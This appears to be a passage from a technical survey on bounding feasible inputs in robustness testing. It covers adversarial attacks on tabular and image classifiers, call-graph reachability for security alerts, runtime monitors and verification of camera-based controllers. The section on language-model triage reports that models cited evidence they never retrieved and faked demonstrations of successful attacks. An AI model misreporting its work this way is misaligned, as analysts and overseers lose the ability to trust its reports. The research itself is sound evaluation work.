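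The number of constraints is a poor guide to how well a classifier withstands attacks. TabNet's accuracy fell to zero on the botnet data, which have 360 constraints, while all five classifiers kept at least 93 per cent accuracy on the malware data, which have only seven. The limit on the size of the change may protect the malware classifiers, because the attack can make only a small total change across 24,222 features.

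On the phishing data, training on adversarial examples narrowed the gap between the two attacks to less than three percentage points for each classifier. It also gave TabNet a robust accuracy of 91.8 per cent. However, the benchmark measures robust accuracy only on phishing links, so a classifier that called nearly everything phishing would score well but be of little use. The detailed results imply that this TabNet also flagged about 59 per cent of legitimate links.

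### Can impossible examples still help in training?

Impossible rows may still be useful in training even if they are left out of a test. Developers would need much less computation if they could train on unrealistic attacks, which are faster to generate than realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the two kinds on text, botnet traffic and malicious Windows programs. A realistic example took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as an unrealistic one made with the fastest method for the same task.

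For text, the unrealistic attack replaces single letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack replaces words with near-synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". For botnets and malware, the unrealistic attack is PGD. The realistic botnet attack is FENCE, which keeps related features consistent. The realistic malware attack is AIMED, which alters actual program files and runs them in isolation to check that they still work.

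The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Task | Relative time for a realistic example | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on unrealistic examples (%) | Trained on realistic examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.7 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 4.7 | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet "Neris" | 7.9 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 22,650 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

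Training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet classifier completely against FENCE, helped the text classifiers somewhat and did almost nothing against altered malware. Using up to four times as many brought no further improvement for text or malware.

The researchers explain this by comparing how the attacks change the data. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved the records in nearly the same direction, and both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. Training against PGD therefore also addressed the weakness that FENCE exploits. In the malware data, the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved the files in quite different directions, and the realistic ones moved them much further.

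The malware experiment also included an attack whose examples all satisfied the known feature rules. Training on them gave 75.8 per cent accuracy, slightly less than ordinary training did. Dyrmishi and colleagues still class these examples as unrealistic because satisfying the rules, though necessary, doesn't guarantee that a working program with those features exists.

Generating the realistic examples is slow but practical. At 45.3 seconds each, the 1,500 that the researchers used for malware would take about 19 hours to generate one after another, while PGD needs three seconds for the same number. For a security product, a gain of 19 percentage points in accuracy seems worth the extra time.

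An input described as unrealistic can still be feasible. The researchers call the successful letter-swap examples unrealistic because a spelling checker caught 87.4 per cent of them, but anyone can type "pKorly" into a review form. An overseer has no reason to leave such inputs out of an inspection unless a spelling checker screens text before it reaches the classifier.

### Attacks that have to survive a change of view

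Changing viewpoints also constrain attacks on physical objects. A camera on a moving car sees a road sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern that fools a classifier in one picture may fail in the next. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They added adversarial patterns to pictures of stop signs, printed the pictures and photographed the prints from different distances and angles. A trained network recognised the sign in most of the photographs.

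"NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles" (Lu et al., 2017) concluded that a car would misread an adversarially altered stop sign only within a small range of distances. The paper left open whether anyone could build an object that fools a network from most viewpoints. If not, it suggested, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical importance.

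Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues built such objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which they released in 2017 and published at a conference in 2018. Earlier attacks had looked for a change that works in one picture. This one looks for a change that works on average over many simulated views. If t stands for one view of the altered object x′, the method maximises

the average over t of log P(wrong label chosen by the attacker | t(x′)),

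while keeping the object's appearance close to the original. The views cover different rotations, distances, lighting and backgrounds.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to make a standard image classifier label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object and only two as a turtle. For a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso, it labelled 59 as an espresso, 31 as some other wrong object and 10 as a baseball.

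The two results are compatible. Lu and colleagues showed that attacks designed for a single view usually fail when the view changes. Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker who plans for the changes can overcome them, just as CAPGD found phishing links that an older attack had missed. But Athalye's team photographed stationary objects and used a classifier, which labels a whole picture. A car uses a detector, which must also find the sign in the scene. Later in 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had fooled a detector with physical stop signs, although the changes to the signs had to be large.

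An overseer who had read only the first of these papers might have excluded adversarial road signs as physically implausible, and would have been proved wrong within the year. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) treats the threat as established, noting that a sticker on a traffic sign can make a model misidentify it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

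Newer classifiers for tabular data are no safer. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL, both pretrained on artificial tables. These models need no further training for a new task because they receive labelled rows, called the *context*, along with the row to classify. Under the CAA attack on the loan data, TabPFNv2 had a robust accuracy of 8.5 per cent and TabICL 10.2 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for STG, the best specialised classifier.

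Djilani and colleagues then gradually replaced rows in the context with attacked ones, which raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9 to as much as 41.2 per cent without changing the model. STG reached 81.5 per cent after training on adversarial examples. The researchers also found that attackers can use the new models to prepare attacks on other classifiers, such as random forests. This makes attacks easier, because the attacker needs little data and does not have to train a substitute model.

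Researchers have also continued to learn rules from data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes CaFA, an attack that extracts relations between features from a dataset, alters the rows and then uses a solver to make them satisfy those relations, much as Sheatsley and colleagues did in 2021. Djilani and colleagues could not use CaFA in their tests because it doesn't work when a dataset has too many constraints.

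*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports a method that fools a loan classifier as effectively as existing constrained attacks do, while following the constraints much more closely. This suggests that the older attacks did not depend on small constraint violations to succeed.

Many studies still leave out the relations between features. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 28 studies enforced these relations, fewer than the number that limited feature values or the number that limited which features an attacker can change. Only 13 enforced all three constraints. According to the review, badly specified rules can let invalid examples through or exclude too many possible attacks.

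One alternative is to give doubtful examples less weight instead of discarding them. Silva and colleagues take this approach in AURORA, a testing tool that they tried on a classifier for network intrusions. AURORA sets a threshold T for how far an altered row may plausibly lie from the original. A row within the threshold counts in full. If it exceeds the threshold by x, its weight is

1 − 0.9x/T when x is at most T, and T/(20(x − T/2)) when x is larger.

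A row that exceeds the threshold by half of T has a weight of 0.55, and one that exceeds it by T has a weight of 0.1. The weight never reaches zero, so an attack that someone wrongly judged implausible still affects the score. In TabularBench, by contrast, if a rule wrongly excludes a real attack, that attack counts as a correct classification.

But distance is only a rough substitute for feasibility. AURORA adds a penalty for an invalid category only when the row is already beyond the threshold, so an impossible row close to the original can count in full. It also gives less weight to a real attack that requires a large change. In the malware tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the altered programs that still ran were more than a thousand times further from their originals than the PGD examples were, on the researchers' relative measure. A score based on distance could therefore give the least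 weight to the attacks that work.

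## How much human review does reachability analysis save in software security?

The exclusions described so far mostly save computing time. In software security they also save analysts work, because analysts don't have to read the alerts that a tool has dismissed. Some researchers have counted the dismissed alerts, and others have run programs to see whether the dismissed code stays unused.

Most programs rely on packages that other people wrote. When someone reports a security flaw in a package, the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Scanners compare a program's packages with the catalogue and raise an alert for each match. A match shows only that the program includes a flawed package, so an analyst still has to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw in that program. In *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), experienced annotators did this for alerts from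 popular open-source projects, taking roughly 30 minutes per case.

*Reachability analysis* is meant to shorten the list by using a *call graph*. The graph has a point for every function in the program and its packages, and an arrow from each function to every function it may call. If no chain of arrows leads from the program to the flawed function, the tool drops the alert.

### Three alerts and one hidden call

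Suppose a photo-sharing program starts in a function called main. Main calls upload, upload calls resize (from an image package), and resize calls readJpeg. A scanner raises three alerts:

| Flawed function | Path from main | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| readJpeg | main → upload → resize → readJpeg | Review |
| readTiff | None | Drop |
| printLabel | None | Drop |

The analyst now has one alert to read instead of three. Skipping the other two relies on the invariant that every function that runs has a path from main in the graph.

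Now suppose that resize handles other picture formats by joining "read" to the file's type and calling the function with that name, a technique called *reflection*. If a user uploads a TIFF file, the program runs the flawed function readTiff. But the name "readTiff" doesn't appear in resize, so the tool still draws no arrow and drops the alert, which now puts the function in the missed region.

A more cautious tool could draw an arrow from resize to every function whose name starts with "read". That would restore the alert, though it might also add alerts about formats the program never accepts. If the whole name came from a settings file, the tool would have to draw an arrow to every function to be safe, and it could then not drop any alerts.

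### How many alerts disappear

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, examined three million releases on Maven, a public store of Java packages. They flagged a release at package level if it relied, directly or indirectly, on a package with a known flaw. This flagged about 40 per cent of the releases. They then used call graphs to look for a path from any function in the release to a flawed function. Only 1.2 per cent of the flagged releases, about 14,000, had one.

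The other 98.8 per cent were not necessarily safe. The researchers could identify a flawed function only from the code change that repaired it, and security notices do not always link to that change. Without the link, the search cannot find a path to the function, even if one exists.

Function-level results can also change which flaw an analyst should look at first. Package-level analysis flagged 233,430 releases for a flaw in jackson-databind, a data-processing package, but only 1,153 had a path to the flaw. It flagged 47,820 releases for a flaw in the less popular dom4j, and 1,438 of those had a path.

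Newer studies report smaller reductions. Pu, Ying and Gu (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, analysed npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. *Supply Chain Reaction* (2025) covers compiled C and C++ programs in Debian, a version of Linux. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, worked on a much smaller scale but read the code behind each alert in their first sample.

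| Study | Sample | What was counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and colleagues | 3 million Java releases | Flagged releases | 98.8% |
| Pu and colleagues | 34 million JavaScript package versions | Potential impacts of flaws | 68% |
| *Supply Chain Reaction* | 24,000 Debian program files, 510 flaws | Files reported per flaw | 28% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 16 projects in four languages | Alerts | 63% |
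| Zhou and colleagues | 12 projects in Go | Alerts | 74% |

The studies counted different things, so averaging their percentages would be meaningless. The 16 projects give the best idea of the work saved. Scanners raised 113 alerts, and the researchers judged only nine of them real. Checking whether each program used the flawed functions cut the list to 42 and kept all nine. At half an hour per alert, the review would fall from about 56 hours to 21. However, Zhou and colleagues did not consider reflection or code that a program loads while running, so both the tool and the human reader could have wrongly dismissed an alert that depends on either.

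For the Go projects, the tool cut 121 alerts to 31, but the researchers do not report manually checking the 90 it dropped. They chose Go because its vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form, which most security notices do not.

Shi and colleagues tested a reachability filter against expert labels on 30 other Go cases, seven of which were real flaws. Their percentages imply that OSV-Scanner, a widely used tool, raised 29 alerts without the filter and 21 with it. The filter therefore saved eight reviews, or 28 per cent, but lost one of the seven real flaws. Another tool, govulncheck, needs a project that builds successfully. It completed only 19 of the 30 cases and found two of the seven flaws.

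Fifteen of the 21 remaining alerts were false. Some paths in a call graph are infeasible because their conditions contradict each other, and even a reachable flaw may be harmless in practice. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the MongoDB database that includes a flawed compression package. The program can reach the flawed code, but its default settings never select that kind of compression for network messages.

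### How often "unreachable" code runs

Running a program can prove that a verdict of "unreachable" is wrong. If a function runs, it is reachable, and a call graph that omits it is incomplete. But a function that does not run in one execution may run in the next, so its absence from a run does not prove that it is unreachable.

Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, applied this test to 13 tools and 1,000 Android apps. They added code to each app to record every function that ran, then gave the app random taps and other inputs for five minutes. On the 126 apps that every tool could analyse, the tools' call graphs left out 61 per cent of the recorded functions on average. The runs executed only 8 per cent of the average app's code, so longer runs would probably have exposed more omissions.

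Many of the omissions involve functions that the app's own code never calls. For example, an app can hand a background task to Android by calling "execute", and Android then runs a function named "doInBackground". The app contains no call to that function, so a tool finds it only if someone has built that Android behavior into the tool. About one in six of the functions that ran were started from outside the app's code. A tool that misses one of these can also miss hundreds of other functions that it leads to.

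Attackers can exploit this. The malicious program Scylla uses Android's job scheduler to start its harmful code, and only four of the 13 tools could trace a path to the point where that code starts.

Islam and Guan (2026), in *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, looked specifically at functions that obtain or may disclose sensitive data. On 261 apps that all five of their tools could process, the call graph from FlowDroid, a well-known tool for finding data leaks, contained a median of 37 per cent of the sensitive functions recorded in use, while Gator's contained 96 per cent. These figures may overstate the tools' coverage, because a function counted as covered if it appeared anywhere in the graph, even without a path leading to it.

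Samhi and colleagues had found Gator to be one of the least complete tools. The two studies used different apps, counted different functions and adapted the tool separately, so an overseer cannot judge a graph by which tool built it.

The most direct evidence about dropped alerts comes from two small Python programs. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) built call graphs with the tool Joern and then ran the programs.

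| Program | Functions | Judged unreachable | Of these, ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 134 | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 98 | 24 | 19 |

The researchers chose these programs because Joern's graphs disagreed with graphs that other researchers had drawn by hand, so the error rates are not typical of Python. But a few missing calls can make many functions look unreachable. Asciinema, which records and replays terminal sessions, stores each command as a value and calls it later, so the line that makes the call does not name the function that will run. Restoring four missing calls in its graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

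A separate scanner had raised six security warnings about asciinema's and Sublist3r's own code. Reachability analysis dismissed five of them as unreachable, but the code behind all five ran. One of the five concerned the function that records the terminal, which is asciinema's main purpose. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski did not establish that an attacker could exploit these five, but nobody would have checked once the warnings were dismissed.

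The hand-drawn graph was not a reliable check either. In asciinema, both it and Joern marked 66 functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran. This may be partly because the people who drew the graph did not count certain implicit operations as calls.

Omissions are less common in some other settings. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a study of 31 Java programs in which the median call graph contained 88 per cent of what ran. They also cite a study of the medical-records system OpenMRS, in which the project's own tests ran the flawed code behind 11 alerts, although an analysis had judged the packages unused. None of these studies gives a general rate at which dropped alerts are real. Estimating one would require carefully investigating each alert in a large sample of dropped alerts.

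### Larger graphs or smaller ones

Suppose a program calls "save" on a document, and its packages define ten kinds of document, each with its own version of "save". Class hierarchy analysis (CHA), the most conservative common method, draws an arrow from the call to all ten versions. More precise methods try to identify which kinds the program creates and draw arrows only to those versions. This removes false alarms, but it also removes a real call if the tool misses the place where the program creates one of the kinds. *FIKA* (2026), which describes a tool for confirming reachability, uses CHA because CHA misses the fewest calls.

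Samhi and colleagues ran FlowDroid with four methods, which the table lists from the most conservative to the most precise. The figures are averages per app.

| Method | Share of the app's functions in the graph | Calls in the graph | Functions that ran but are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHA | 38% | 399,975 | 1,294 |
| RTA | 24% | 227,493 | 1,499 |
| VTA | 18% | 109,519 | 1,621 |
| SPARK | 5% | 15,250 | 1,965 |

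An average app has about 71,000 functions, so switching from CHA to SPARK removes roughly 23,000 of them from consideration. At least 671 of the removed functions ran within five minutes. Samhi and colleagues could not determine whether the fault lies in the precise methods or in the programs that implement them.

Even CHA leaves out 1,294 functions that ran, so its graph is not an over-approximation here, although it also contains many calls that may never happen. A larger graph reduces the risk of dropping a real alert but does not remove it.

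Larger graphs also take more computing power. In the tests by Islam and Guan, Gator's median graph had 1.67 million calls and FlowDroid's had 13,570. Gator produced no graph for 322 of 1,055 apps, mostly because it ran out of memory. An overseer has to treat these apps as unexamined, since a crashed run gives no evidence that any function is unreachable.

A tool can also express uncertainty instead of answering only yes or no. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding and repairing flaws, marks direct calls as strong and inferred calls as weak. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski changed "unreachable" to "unknown" when a function's name or surroundings suggested that the graph was incomplete. This corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts for asciinema and 15 of the 19 for Sublist3r, but it corrected none of the five dismissed security warnings. In those five cases, the missing calls were several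 steps away from the functions, farther than the rule checked.

### Triage by language models

A language model can read a program's code and settings as well as its calls, so it can also judge alerts that depend on configuration. Shi and colleagues gave nine models 75 alerts from Python, Java and Go projects. Experts had judged 22 of the alerts real and dismissed the rest, 38 because the flawed code was unreachable and 15 for other reasons, such as a setting that prevents the attack.

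The table gives averages over three runs, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Alerts left to review | Real flaws missed (of 22) | Cost per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 25 | 2.7 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 18 | 6 | $1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | About 14 | 13 | $0.03 |

An analyst who read only the alerts that Opus confirmed would skip two-thirds of the list and miss about one in eight real flaws. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such misses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 73 per cent of the alerts correctly, but a program that dismissed every alert would be correct on 71 per cent while missing every real flaw.

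Barsch and colleagues obtained worse results with newer models on 54 cases in C and C++. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which gives real and false alerts equal weight, so guessing scores 0.5. Working alone, the models scored between 0.56 (Claude Opus 5.5) and 0.67 (Qwen 3.8). The test included packages with no known flaw, and many models hedged on these or reported a flaw that did not exist. These mistakes waste an analyst's time but do not hide a real flaw.

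The researchers then recorded every file, command and web page that a model used, and had other models check its claims against that record. With four such judges, Qwen 3.8 reached 0.82. The researchers also found from the records that models had cited evidence they never retrieved and had written demonstrations that faked a successful attack.

Both studies scored the models' verdicts against known answers, but neither timed analysts who used those verdicts, so the hours that language models save remain an estimate.

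## What can be done when the inputs are images?

A call graph or a law of motion gives an overseer a rule for deciding which inputs to skip, even if the rule is sometimes wrong. There is no similar rule for camera images. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all combinations of those numbers look like noise. Only a tiny fraction are images that a camera could take, and nobody knows a formula that separates them from the rest. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead. Those images also depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

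An overseer could avoid deciding which images are feasible by checking every combination of pixel values. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that such checks always produce counterexamples very unlike anything a camera records, such as images without texture, and that experts reject these counterexamples.

### How many counterexamples are real errors?

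Many researchers instead check only pictures that differ slightly from a real one, and count any change in the network's label as a counterexample. But the new label may be reasonable, since a small change can make a badly written 0 look like a 6.

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often this happens. The researchers ran a leading verifier on about 1,000 handwritten digits and let each pixel change by up to 3 per cent of the range from black to white. For one small network, the verifier found 695 counterexamples. Nine other networks stood in for a domain expert to judge each one, and the researchers normally accepted a label as plausible if at least three of the nine chose it. They then checked all 695 verdicts by hand.

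| Verdict of the nine networks | False alarm by hand | Real error by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Real error | 44 | 603 | 647 |
| Total | 79 | 616 | 695 |

In the hand check, 11.4 per cent of the counterexamples were false alarms. (The paper's text gives 12.86 per cent, which does not match its counts.) For a network that classifies small colour photographs, 35 of 615 counterexamples, or 5.7 per cent, were false alarms. The researchers suggest that photographs resemble two classes at once less often than digits do.

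Using the nine networks to dismiss counterexamples would save only 48 reviews and would discard 13 real errors. Changing the query worked better. Afzal and colleagues restricted the verifier's search to labels that the nine networks had not accepted for the original picture. It then found 682 counterexamples, of which only 22 were false alarms. But the new query is a weaker test, because if the nine networks wrongly accept a label, the verifier no longer reports the same mistake in the network under test.

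The study tested whether a label was justifiable, not whether the picture could occur in use. A clear 1 with a faint pattern of altered pixels counts as a real error if the network classifies it as a 3, even if no pen or scanner would produce that pattern. An overseer who cares only about feasible inputs might therefore dismiss many more than 11 per cent, though an attacker may be able to produce patterns that would not occur naturally.

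### Ranges recorded inside the network

Cheng and colleagues examined a network from the car maker Audi that reads a camera image and computes the next point a car should drive to. They wanted to prove, for example, that its output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. They started the proof at one of the network's last layers, which has far fewer values, instead of at the pixels.

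They first ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each unit in that layer. If a unit's values lay between −0.1 and 0.6, that became its range. To express "the road bends to the right" in a form that a solver can use, they also trained a small network, the *characterizer*, on images that people had labelled. It reads the same layer and outputs 1 if the road bends to the right.

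Write v for the values in the layer, h for the characterizer and g for the remaining layers of the main network. The solver then searches for values v that meet three conditions:

each value in v lies in its recorded range, h(v) = 1, and g(v) is a forbidden output.

If no values satisfy all the conditions, the network cannot produce the forbidden output for any image that keeps the units within their ranges and that the characterizer classifies as a right-hand bend. In the car, a runtime monitor compares each unit's value with its range and warns when the value falls outside it.

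Suppose three training images give two units the values (0, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.7). The recorded ranges are then 0 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.7, which allow the pair (0, 0.7). That pair is unlike any of the three and could cause a false alarm. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by also recording the difference between neighbouring units, which here is always 0.1. But the ranges exclude the pair (0.8, 0.9), which a low sun might produce on a real road. The recorded set is therefore an under-approximation, as the researchers acknowledge, and the proof needs the monitor because it holds only while the values stay inside that set. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, add a small margin to both ends of each range, but an engineer has to choose its size.

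The monitor detects every departure from the ranges because it reads the same values as the network, but it cannot detect a mistake by the characterizer. Suppose snow hides a right-hand bend, and the image produces the same values in the late layer as a straight road does. The values lie within their ranges, so the monitor gives no warning. The characterizer outputs 0, so the proof does not cover the image, and the network may steer left. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a bend that the characterizer misses, and they claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ. Estimating γ requires labelled images that represent real use, including snow.

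Under these conditions, they proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on there, and suspect that the network itself is at fault. The characterizer did little better than chance at detecting another condition, traffic in the neighbouring lanes, probably because the late layers no longer contained that information. All the data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, though with different weather and lanes.

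An earlier monitor shows the trade-off between frequent warnings and missed errors. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which units in a late layer were on or off for correctly classified training images. Their monitor warns when a new pattern differs by more than a chosen number of units from every pattern recorded for the predicted class. They tested it on a digit classifier that mislabelled 1.19 per cent of images. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

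| Units allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Warnings where the label was wrong | Wrong labels that came with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

With the most tolerant setting, warnings are rare and nearly a third of them are justified, but about five out of six errors trigger no warning. An unfamiliar pattern is only loosely related to a wrong answer. The network's confidence can also be misleading. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, it labelled around 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

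### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Another approach is to train a network to imitate the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft that uses a camera on its wing to steer itself along a runway. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. The steering network receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

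The researchers trained a *generator*, which turns a state into a plausible image, and connected its output to the steering network. The generator has two further inputs, called latent variables, because one state can produce different images, depending for instance on whether the aircraft is next to a painted dash of the centre line or a gap. If s is the state, z the latent variables, G the generator and c the steering network, the combined controller is c(G(s, z)). It has only four inputs, so the reachability methods for ordinary controllers can handle it. The proof has to cover every z in a chosen range.

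Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading is reasonably close to the runway's. If that heading is within 10 degrees of the runway's, the aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays close. The proof was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards, which probably has no time to turn.

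These guarantees apply to the images that the generator can produce. Its 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed 200 metres of a single runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They found that extreme latent values produced images with artefacts, so they cut the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36 per cent of the possible latent values from the proof.

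To test the generator, they calculated how far each training image lies from the closest image the generator can produce. The test showed that a rival generator rarely drew the dashes of the centre line. But the test can only find missing scenes that appear in the training images, so a scene absent from both the training images and the generator's output does not affect the score.

Later work has made the proofs much tighter. Cai and colleagues joined several time steps of generator, controller and physics into one large network, which keeps the links between steps. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175 per cent larger than theirs. They also created the camera-based braking problem mentioned earlier, but could settle only some of its 10,000 cells.

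*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settles all the remaining cells by combining simulation with forward and backward analysis. It also introduces a new generator for a colour version of the problem. The table includes each generator's structural similarity to held-out images, where 1 means identical.

| Generator | Verified by | Similarity | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Cells left open |
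|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New colour generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A GAN (generative adversarial network) is a generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The grey GAN reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses most of its structure. The only complete result in the table is for this GAN, the less faithful of the two, and it took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the open cells for the colour version, and they estimate that the whole problem would take about 3,600 hours.

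For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to change the system under test. The original problem estimates distance with an attention network, which is hard to verify, so they used a simpler convolutional network. In a separate comparison, the tool verified 10 cells in about 10 hours with an attention network of the original size, and 120 with the convolutional network. The convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17.

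Researchers disagree about the latent variables. A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so an overseer cannot tell which conditions a given range covers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that the variables mainly add images that no camera would take. Their generator has no latent variables and produces exactly one image per state. They also train it so that the controller responds to each generated image as it would to the real one. In four test systems, its bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN's. Runs with generated images differed from runs with the original images by 4.45 per cent of the state range on a braking system, and by less than 1 per cent on the other three.

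Akinwande and colleagues object that a generator of this kind leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. The same car at the same distance can look different at dusk, so one image per state under-approximates the possible inputs. In their generator, the latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting, and the proof covers a stated range of each. This seems better for an audit, because a reader can see which conditions the engineers included. However, the stated ranges don't show that the generator renders those conditions correctly. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested it only on simulated images, and there is no formal guarantee that its images match those from a real camera.

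### Bounding the error instead of the image

A controller often uses an image only to estimate a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position and heading. An overseer can then leave the images out of the proof and assume a limit on how wrong the estimate can be. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the estimate as x + e, where x is the true state and e is an error within fixed bounds. It then checks whether the system stays safe if the worst possible error occurs at every moment.

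Let l(x) be the distance to the edge of the runway, negative once the aircraft has left it. Let V(x, t) be the smallest such distance from time t until the end of the run under the worst errors. At the end of the run, V equals l. For each earlier moment, a computer works backwards in small steps:

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the minimum over e of V(x′, t + Δt),

where x′ is the state that the aircraft reaches after a short time Δt if the controller acts on x + e. If V is above zero for a starting state, no sequence of permitted errors can push the aircraft off the runway. As the steps shrink towards zero, this rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, after which the method is named.

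Lin and colleagues applied the method to the taxiing aircraft, using errors measured on simulated runway images. They tried wider and wider bounds, each covering a larger share of those errors. An aircraft starting on the centre line was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, but the same controller was unsafe when they covered 99.7 per cent.

The proof therefore excludes roughly the largest three errors in every thousand. If the aircraft takes one reading per second and the errors are independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs contain at least one excluded error (1 − 0.9968²⁰). Most of those runs would probably end safely, since a single bad reading rarely steers an aircraft off a runway. But errors from images are seldom independent. For example, glare that spoils one reading is likely to spoil the next few.

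The researchers used the method to find other controller settings that stay safe at 99.7 per cent. In a second case study, a lunar rover's position error grows by 0.1 metres for every second it drives without headlights, and returns to zero when it switches them on. The researchers calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, so the rover can keep its error within the bound. They also compared the method with random testing, which missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision, even with 10,000 simulated runs from each starting state.

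An error bound covers any image that yields an accurate enough position estimate, even one taken in weather that nobody recorded. However, a monitor cannot check the bound directly during operation, because that requires the true position, which the camera is used to estimate. A second sensor can provide a comparison, but it also has errors.

### Scenes missing from the data

All these methods take their limits from recorded or simulated images, so they share the weakness of any pattern in past data. Rare scenes are the most likely to be missing from those images, yet they can still occur often in use. If one image in 20,000 shows a flooded road that reflects the sky, a set of 10,000 independent images has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. A camera that takes 20 images per second, as in the braking problem, would record such an image 3.6 times per hour on average. Images taken seconds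 apart on the same road are far from independent, which makes the chance of missing the flooded road higher.

Testing on images held back from training does not solve this, because they usually come from the same roads, runways or simulators as the training images. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka expect real driving to differ from the test data, and they think this makes any claim about probabilities hard to certify. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan add that engineers often define the operating range only through the images they collected. A missing scene then looks like one the engineers excluded on purpose.

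When a flooded road does appear, the image may push a unit outside its recorded range and trigger a warning. A proof based on a generator or an error bound includes no such check. An engineer could add a range monitor to either system, but it would miss any image that keeps every unit within its range.

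## Can the possible inputs be bounded for language models and agents?

Engineers can base a proof about a runway camera on a few numbers, such as the aircraft's position and heading, because these determine most of what appears in the image. There is no comparable set of numbers for what people write to a language model. The model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but anyone can paste gibberish into a chat window, and neither physics nor the data format rules it out.

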